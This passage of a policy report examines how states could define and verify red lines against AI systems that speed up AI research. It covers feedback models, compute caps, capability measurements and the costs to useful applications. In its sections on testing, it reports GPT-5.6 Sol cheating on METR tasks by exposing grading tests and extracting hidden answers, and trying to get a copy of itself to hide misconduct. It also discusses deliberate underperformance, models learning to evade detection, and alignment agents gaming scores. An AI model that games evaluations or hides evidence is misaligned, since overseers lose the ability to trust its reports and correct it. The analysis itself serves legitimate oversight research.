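However, a developer also speeds up when it doubles its chips or hires more researchers. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could offer only a best guess of how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. A cap on total progress avoids the need to separate these causes, but it treats a state that buys more chips the same as a state whose AI has begun to improve itself.

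Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a mathematical account of the difference. The model asks whether a small gain in AI research ability leads to larger or smaller gains in later rounds of development. The answer depends on a ratio:

R = χa / σ

Here, a is how strongly a gain in research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ (chi) is the fraction of that boost that reaches the next system after losses in testing, integration and training. σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify one another from cycle to cycle if R is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1.

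Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, but slow tests and reviews halve that gain, and the same improvement makes further progress 2% harder. R is then 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75, so the effect fades. If the company automates its reviews and keeps 80% of the gain, R rises to 0.8 × 3 / 2 = 1.2 and progress becomes self-amplifying, even though the model is no better than before.

In Burtsev's basic model, adding chips or researchers speeds up research without changing R, so rapid progress does not prove that AI is improving itself. Slow progress does not rule it out either, because the extra progress from an improvement can grow at a rate of at most (ln R)/τ, where τ (tau) is the time before the improvement comes back as greater research ability. With R = 1.2 and τ = 6 months, the extra progress takes at least about 23 months to double, so a speed limit could easily miss self-improvement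 in its early stages.

In Burtsev's simulations, going from broadly human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without AI feedback and less than six months with very strong feedback. Even in a scenario where R never reaches 1, superintelligence arrives about 22 years sooner, so a state would have reason to worry below that threshold too. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the strength of the feedback or several other values, and Burtsev chose them to show different patterns of growth.

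To enforce a line at R = 1, inspectors would have to measure how much AI ability speeds up later research and what fraction of the gains reaches the next model. They would also need to know the length of the development cycle and how quickly progress gets harder. They would have to get all of this from inside the company, over several generations of models.

Even then, looking at one company would not be enough. Burtsev shows that laboratories that learn from one another can form a self-amplifying network even when none of them is self-amplifying alone. If two laboratories each have an internal ratio of 0.6 and each gains another 0.5 from the other's advances, the combined ratio is 1.1.

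Spillover raises R even if the developer doesn't intend it, because a model trained for programming also writes better research code, which raises a. A government has more control over χ. It could require people to review AI-generated research before any of it goes into the next model. Less of the gain would then feed back, but useful improvements would slow too.

A minimum time between generations might be easier to enforce than a cap on R. Ord studies the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build. He shows mathematically that capability can head for infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. A rule that made developers wait six months before using a new model to build its successor would prevent this extreme case. Progress could still be alarmingly fast, because each generation could improve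 by more than the last. Developers also update their models all the time, and would argue about which updates count as a new generation.

### Chips, training size and research topics

An input line limits what goes into making a model, whatever the model can do. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. Its main limits are these:

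| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report it in advance, use only approved methods and need consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start slightly below the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

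Owners would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so training a forbidden model on a cluster small enough to escape the rule would be impractical.

Spillover hardly matters when inspectors are counting operations, because the count is the same whether a company wants a model for banks, hospitals or AI research. Under the draft, if a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, its work is also "assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so the programming company could not defend itself by showing who its customers are.

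But the draft treaty avoids the spillover problem by accepting the breadth that Abecassis warned about in his essay on MAIM. If nobody can separate an AI's progress in programming from its progress in research, the treaty stops both. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI abilities and America's technological lead, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is some precedent for a limit set below what states already have, since it made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships.

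Existing models would remain in use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of them had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of these, so a recall would not work. The draft limits only how much further they may be trained.

It therefore does not cover spillover that has already happened. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. They also warned that once someone has trained a model that can substantially automate AI development, a treaty must control its use as well, which requires more invasive monitoring. A year later, agents were doing nearly all the engineering in whole research projects. If states signed the agreement in late 2026, the models that already existed would be much closer to human-level AI research than those its drafters had in mind,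 and better scaffolding might bring them closer still.

The draft also restricts research, because a limit on training size achieves little if researchers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with less training. The restrictions cover better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training over unmonitored sites, and work on designing or making better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

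Under that condition, officials would again have to decide whether a method belongs to an application or to the forbidden field, a decision that counting operations had let them avoid. If a researcher finds a way to train programming models with half the computing power, for example, the same method will probably work for general models.

### How algorithmic progress weakens input limits

Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year:

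computing power needed after t years = C / 3ᵗ

where C is the amount needed now. At this rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years, and the ban would no longer catch it. The limit on chips would also have to shrink. To give the same protection, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Yet the drafters already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

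Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds at once after such a discovery, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council, so either could keep a limit that had become too loose.

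Spillover further weakens limits on training size, because models that program well can help researchers find more efficient training methods. The limits therefore depend on the research ban, which is harder to define and much harder for other states to check.

### How precise the line has to be

Numerical limits at least give both sides a definite standard. Scher and colleagues note that such caps are common in treaties because they avoid disputes over what words mean. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

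A line against autonomous research has no such number, which makes it vulnerable to salami slicing. A developer could hand 90% of its research work to AI, then 91%, then 92%, and no rival would risk a war over one percentage point. But under Amdahl's law, each added point speeds up research more than the one before. If AI does its share a hundred times faster than people, going from 90% to 91% raises the overall speedup from about 9 times to 10, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from about 34 times to 50. A state that waits for an undeniable violation before responding may therefore act only after the largest gains in speed.

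Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No rival has wanted to test where that threshold lies, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that law often uses vague words such as "reasonable", and that tax law, which mostly avoids them, is particularly fragile. A vague line might even discourage salami slicing, since the developer cannot know which small step will provoke a response.

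The point about tax law applies to input limits too. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP encourages runs just below that limit, although the draft treaty's monitoring of much smaller runs would make these easier to spot. Breaches are harder to notice in AI research than in the cyber example. A whole country would notice a power cut, whereas a laboratory can move from supervised to unsupervised research without any event visible to outsiders. The word "reasonable" also works in law because courts decide what it means in each case, and rival states have no such court.

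Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks between states to help clarify the line. If talks fail, they say, early acts of escalation would show that a state has crossed it. They agree that a line can be too vague, and that threatening sabotage over "AGI" would not usefully shape a rival's expectations. Spillover leaves even less room for vagueness. If the line might cover any highly capable programming model, a company with no interest in recursion cannot tell whether it is in danger. It may abandon useful work, or it may carry on, see that nothing happens and stop taking the warning seriously.

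### Graded responses

Liu Chong would replace the single line with a system of responses that change with the risk, because he thinks AI is changing too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous systems. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He made the proposal in September 2026, shortly after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean news report by 최 based on the *South China Morning Post*, summarises his argument.

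He would have the two governments begin by agreeing on how much autonomy is dangerous, which actions by a model count as security incidents, and when a growing risk means a developer should slow or stop training. Neither would have to share its core technology or copy the other's industrial policy.

A graduated response suits spillover better than a single line does, because research ability grows gradually and the response can grow with it. The company whose programming model turned out to be a good researcher might first have to answer questions, then accept limits on using the model for AI research. It would have to stop training only if it kept removing people from the process. Salami slicing would also be less attractive if every small step brought a penalty. MAIM's ladder of escalating sabotage is similar, but its measures are much harsher.

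Each level still needs its own boundary, and the point at which training must stop is itself a red line. The main advantage of Liu's approach is that most mistakes would be less serious. A state that misjudged a lower level would send an unnecessary question or inspection, whereas misjudging a single red line might lead it to attack a data centre.

The United States and China have so far agreed on very little of this. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi, Trump said that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs found little further detail in China's short record of the meeting. The two governments had already planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely use would be to report an AI agent breaking into websites or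 other internet resources in either country. Even for this, he said, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A break-in has a date and a victim, so it should be much easier to define than a gradual rise in research ability.

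## Measuring how close a system is to the line

A government that has drawn a line on research ability needs to know how close a system is to it. The measures available in autumn 2026 tracked different things, so they could all be true even though they seemed to disagree. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. In September OpenAI said it had an automated research intern. The same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a developer's safety report on a model) found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. In November METR judged that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before.

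### Time horizons

METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of task it can complete, counted in hours of skilled human work. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and records how often it finishes each one. METR then fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

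chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was only 1 hour 10 minutes, the longest that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reported that March. These two figures imply a b of about 0.6, which would give the model roughly a one-in-three chance at a 40-hour task. Five independent attempts would include at least one success about 86% of the time, and a computer could pick it out if the answer can be checked automatically. These estimates extend the curve well past METR's longest tasks, and repeated attempts by one model tend to fail in the same places. Still, a 12-hour horizon does not put longer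 work out of reach.

Models are quickly outgrowing this measure. In late 2025, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged that the model posed little risk of automating AI research. A few months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, close to the most it could measure without new tasks. Beyond that point the test gives only a minimum, so a government could not use it to tell a 20-hour model from a 60-hour one.

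Cheating is a further problem. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

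| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make a model look weaker than it is, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

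Even a reliable time horizon would be only a proxy for the ability to do AI research, because METR's tasks are software tasks with defined goals and barely test research taste.

### Tests of research engineering

Other tests have models do parts of AI research directly. In CORE-Bench, a model receives a published paper's code and data and must reproduce the findings by rerunning the analysis. Anthropic reports that AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later, meaning their scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, finds that tests across the field are saturating in months when they were meant to last for years. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quotes a reader of an Anthropic system card who noticed that the company described all of its AI research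 tests as close to saturation.

These tests are more useful for ruling out human-level research ability than for confirming it. A system that cannot rerun someone else's experiment, even after a serious attempt to elicit its abilities, is unlikely to be able to replace a research staff. But a system that can may still be far from replacing one, like the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. By late 2026, the leading models mostly did too well on such tests for the results to rule out human-level ability.

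Chan and colleagues add that benchmarks may not reflect how much research developers have automated. They suggest tracking developers directly, for example by measuring the share of research spending that goes to capital such as chips rather than to staff. If a company's research budget shifts steadily from salaries to computing, machines are probably doing more of the work, though the company could also be running larger experiments.

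### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures AI use rather than ability. According to Globaia, a site that charts AI data, the index divides the making of a model into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run. Each month Claude rates how much of each task AI did, using internal records such as Slack messages. The ratings follow a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the two levels that matter most here. At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

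Claude's share of work at AL4 went from 1% in March to 12% in May and 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Claude graded its own contribution, and Anthropic compared its ratings with those of staff. They matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings therefore seem reasonably consistent, although a check by the same company cannot rule out a bias that Claude and the staff share.

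The index is a fair measure for a red line against conduct, such as removing people from research, but a poor one for a line against ability. Epoch AI's map of 62 research tasks rates writing code and launching training runs as led by AI. It puts choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and dividing up the chips at level 1, where AI helps people think and people decide. Those few decisions direct all the rest, so AI could lead 90% of tasks and still be unable to run the laboratory. The index also depends on company rules, so if Anthropic required closer supervision, Claude's share would fall although the model was no weaker.

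OpenAI announced its research intern in early September, in a post mentioned in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The claim to have built one rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and people had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help is useful but still far from doing AI research at a human level.

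### How fast a developer is advancing

The most direct way to see whether AI is speeding up research is to measure the speed of research. METR did this at Anthropic with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, from which METR calculated a ratio of 1.9. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

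The ratio drops to 1.4 if the comparison includes other developers' models. Globaia relays two readings from METR. If Anthropic had been trailing its rivals in 2025, part of its later gain was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, their old scores were inflated and 1.4 is too low.

Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but still attributed only about 80% of the recent speed-up to AI.

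Evidence from individual researchers is also hard to interpret. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model told the company they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These numbers came from informal polls and interviews. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them.

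The amount of code is at least easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line were as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he discloses that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

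Controlled trials should settle how much AI speeds up developers, but AI has made them harder to run. METR's trials compare how long developers take on tasks with and without AI. By February 2026, many developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, according to METR (2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The developers who decline are probably those AI helps most, so the trials now tend to understate the effect, whereas polls of enthusiastic staff probably overstate it.

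Overall progress can only double even when some of the work gets much faster. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged makes the whole about twice as fast.

A change in the speed of progress also takes time to detect. METR needed a year of scores to estimate the new trend, which still has two possible explanations. Globaia cites writers at Scheme, an AI policy publication, who point out that the pace may have jumped only once, perhaps because of a single larger training run. Progress would then continue at the new pace. But if each gain is speeding up the next, the pace will keep rising. The data cannot yet show which explanation is correct, and this is what a government with a red line against recursion would most want to know.

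### The companies' thresholds

Leading developers have set their own thresholds for AI research ability and committed to assess the danger and add protections as a model approaches them. A government might hope to adopt one of these thresholds unchanged.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic measured AI's effect on research speed against a factor of two. In the public version, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

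METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that, on her reading, Anthropic had already passed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

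How can this be squared with a system card that found no sustained doubling due to AI? Part of the answer is the phrase "due to AI". Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. If the causes multiply one another, AI's own contribution is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Anthropic would then have reached a threshold for total speed, but not one for the part caused by AI. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4, so even someone with access to the company could not tell from this evidence whether a threshold has been reached. thezvi reports that the Opus 5.5 card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, which fits this range. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish, in his reply to METR, promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

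OpenAI sets its line much further out, at fully automated AI research. This is the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. One sign of reaching it is an agent better than human research scientists. The other is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. METR judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the threshold.

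In 2025, Google DeepMind described the danger as the misuse of "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress" (quoted by Clymer and colleagues). Its framework from that year has one level for models that have already helped push AI progress substantially above its historical rate, and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost.

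A developer advancing three times as fast as it used to would be past Anthropic's factor of two and well short of OpenAI's factor of five. Whether it had reached Google DeepMind's level would depend on the meaning of "substantially". The companies also measure the speedup from different years. Each firm wrote its own rules, and a rival state could not treat them as one line.

An alarm that goes off only at full automation would come particularly late. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report and objected that the company had overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. Six months later, METR described roughly that situation at Anthropic.

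For now, governments depend on what developers choose to show them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that nearly all of it comes from patchy, voluntary disclosure.

### Why tests understate ability

A test shows only what a model did under particular conditions, and its developer or a customer may later get better performance from it. The most obvious reason is that testers may not elicit the model's full ability. Outside testers have limited time and budgets, and they often use their own simple scaffold so that they can compare models fairly. A developer can run thousands of copies of the model with tools built for it. The developer also has a reason not to try too hard in an official test if a high score would bring restrictions.

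Developers also have better models than the ones outsiders can test, so a government that tests only what companies sell will always be some months behind. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October 2026. The system card of a released model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at about 1.7. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, mainly because it included newer internal models.

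Better scaffolding can also make any test result out of date. A model that passes an inspection in January may be a much better research engineer in June without further training. Inspectors would have to retest old models whenever someone improved the tools, including those that anyone can download.

The hardest problem to correct for is a model recognising that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI disclosed attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. A model that behaves this way could also underperform on purpose, so a low score would be weak evidence that it lacks the ability. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch. It would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because training might have taught that model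 to avoid detection.

Tests sometimes overestimate a system's ability, because the model may have seen the answers in training or developers may have tuned it to the benchmark. Clymer and colleagues say current benchmarks could either overestimate or underestimate research automation. But underestimation is the more dangerous mistake for a state worried about a sudden breakout.

### How early the alarm has to sound

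A safety margin can make up for some of this. Suppose a government sets the line at a 40-hour time horizon. A working week is a natural choice, and in four of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers described progress toward automated AI research as a move from tasks of one or two hours to projects of 40 hours or more. The government can test only now and then, models improve between tests, and each test misses some ability. The alarm must therefore sound at

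alarm level = L / (2^(m/d) × e)

where L is the line, m is the number of months between tests, d is the doubling time of the horizon in months, and e is the factor by which testing understates ability.

This example assumes that tests come every six months and that elicitation reveals only half of a system's true time horizon. With a doubling time of four months, close to the 129 days that Globaia gives for METR's data since 2023, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.83, between tests. The alarm level is then 40 hours / (2.83 × 2), or about 7 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, roughly METR's average since 2019, it is about 11 hours.

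| Months between tests | Doubling time (months) | Ability missed by testing | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | Factor of 2 | 7 hours |
| 6 | 7 | Factor of 2 | 11 hours |
| 6 | 4 | Factor of 4 | 3.5 hours |
| 1 | 4 | Factor of 2 | 17 hours |

The 40-hour line, the testing schedule and the elicitation factors are assumptions made for this example. Nobody has measured how much elicitation misses in general, and the result is sensitive to it. Monthly testing helps a great deal, but probably only a developer or its home government would have the access it requires. The table also leaves no time to respond. If a government needed three months to confirm a result and act on it, the 7-hour alarm would have to drop to about 4 hours.

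Claude Opus 4.6, with a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, would have set off both the 7-hour and the 11-hour alarm in February 2026. If the test had understated its horizon by a factor of two, the real figure would have been 24 hours. With horizons doubling every four months, the best models would then have reached the 40-hour line about three months later, well before the next test in August. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested that June, would have set off both alarms under METR's strictest scoring method, and under the other two it was already far over the line.

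Opus 4.6 was a commercial model that people bought to write software, and Claude Opus 4.8, a later version, still could not produce sound research in the summer of 2026. An alarm based on programming tasks will sound for nearly every good programming model, because a gain in programming raises the horizon even if research judgment does not improve. If states answered each alarm with sabotage, they would be attacking ordinary software companies. An alarm this early can reasonably trigger only closer inspection, including tests of whether the model can choose experiments and recognise when an idea has failed.

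## Keeping useful applications on the permitted side

If gains in programming ability spill over strongly into AI research, a red line on AI research ability also limits programming ability. Developers cannot predict exactly how capable a training run will make a model, so a cautious developer would stop well short of the line, and its customers would get a weaker programming model than it could have built.

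The cap would affect much more than programming tools. A scientific assistant writes code to analyse data, and a good one can tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because the test was flawed, which is the judgment the agents lacked in the NeurIPS experiment. Cyber defenders want models that can find and repair flaws in large programs. Safety researchers want AI to help make other AI systems more honest, which is itself AI research.

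### Three kinds of cost

A red line can make people give up systems they already use, forgo better ones that developers would otherwise have built, or accept restrictions on permitted systems. A hospital, for example, might have to switch off its transcription software, keep it but never get a more accurate version, or get the better version but let inspectors read its usage records.

| What the line forbids | Withdrawing systems in use | Forgoing better systems | Restricting permitted systems |
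|---|---|---|---|
| An ability | Only if a system in use is already over the line | Yes, including better programming models | Little |
| A conduct | No | Little | Yes, people must stay in control of AI research |
| A speed | No | Better systems arrive later | Possibly, if developers must slow their use of AI in research |
| An input | Not under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which keeps existing applications | Yes, in nearly every field that uses general models | Yes, through monitored chips and limits on further training |

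Withdrawing AI systems that people already use would cause the loudest protest. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier trained to recognise AI-written code on the work of about 160,000 developers, and estimates that AI writes 29% of the functions (small units of a program) in American developers' code in the programming language Python. A government could avoid this protest by exempting every system already on sale. But better scaffolding can push an old model past a limit on ability months after its release, and the government would then have to withdraw the model or ignore the breach.

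### What better programming tools are worth

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied what developers gain from AI programming tools. They used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, output rose as follows:

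| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If withdrawing the tools reversed these effects, developers would make 64% fewer commits but only 23% fewer releases. The effect on users might be even smaller. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

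The study measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit. Developers also chose whether to adopt the tools. Randomised evidence exists for the earliest generation of tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three field experiments with 4,867 developers and finds that autocomplete raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a wide margin of error.

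The gains shrink on the way to a release because people still have to review the code, fit the changes together and decide what to publish. In the study's economic model, even unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by a limited factor:

largest possible gain = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ (theta) is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when it receives 1% more code, and σ (sigma) measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. The formula applies when σ is below 1, and Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25. With that estimate and a θ of 0.5, unlimited code would raise the stage's output by only 26%.

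A cap that affected only the writing of code would therefore give up fairly little. The next large gain would probably come from AI that could also review the work and decide what was worth releasing. A model that could do this for a bank would be much closer to doing it for an AI laboratory, so the improvements customers would value most may be the ones most likely to cross the red line.

### Safety research that is also AI research

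In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see each other's scores before trying again.

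The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, including on tests they had never seen. Separately, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts. However, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

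In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

An AI system helped train a stronger one for the sake of safety. A government that exempted safety research from its red line would have trouble separating this work from the research it wants to stop. The agents work by raising a score, so a developer could probably replace the honesty score with a programming score and keep most of the system.

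A line at full human-level research would still permit these agents, since people chose the faults and built the tests, but a much lower line, set to give earlier warning, might ban them. How much states would lose by banning them depends on whether the agents can also handle safety problems that lack a clear score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its next model is safe. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

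### Exempting useful work

A state could try to keep useful systems legal by limiting their knowledge, the tasks they will perform or who may use them. Any such exemption has to hold up even when ability in permitted fields spills over into AI research, and even when someone who has the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) retrains it.

| Exemption | Does it survive spillover? | Does it survive retraining? |
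|---|---|---|
| Narrow models | Yes for driving or proteins, no for programming | Mostly |
| Removing AI research from the training data | Probably not | No, judging by biology |
| Refusing AI research requests | Only partly | No |
| Licensed access | Yes for customers, no for the developer | Only while the weights stay secure |
| Limits on use, with monitoring | Better than the others | Only while the weights stay at monitored sites |

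Narrow models work well when the task is far from programming. A model that steers a car cannot write training code, and giving it that ability would take nearly as much work as training a new one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues explicitly exempts self-driving cars and similar applications. But a narrow programming model can already do a large part of an AI researcher's work. Many scientific assistants also need to read papers and write code, so they would not qualify as narrow.

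### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Developers could try to build a general model that knows nothing about AI research by leaving the subject out of its training data. Two groups have tested this approach in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text containing terms linked to biological threats and trained language models from scratch on the rest. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins.

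| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of models | 6.9 billion parameters | 8 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Data removed | About 8% of documents under the stricter filter | Proteins from viruses |
| Loss in the filtered subject | Down to guessing on one of two main tests | Worse predictions about viral proteins, mainly in larger models |
| Loss in other subjects | None found | Little or none |
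| Retraining that undid the filter | Up to 10,000 steps | 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip for the largest model |

O'Brien and colleagues present their result as a success because earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. Maiwald and colleagues are less impressed. They put the cost of undoing their own filter at $47 to $79, and estimate that someone who already had suitable data and knew how to retrain a model could undo the language-model filter for less than $100.

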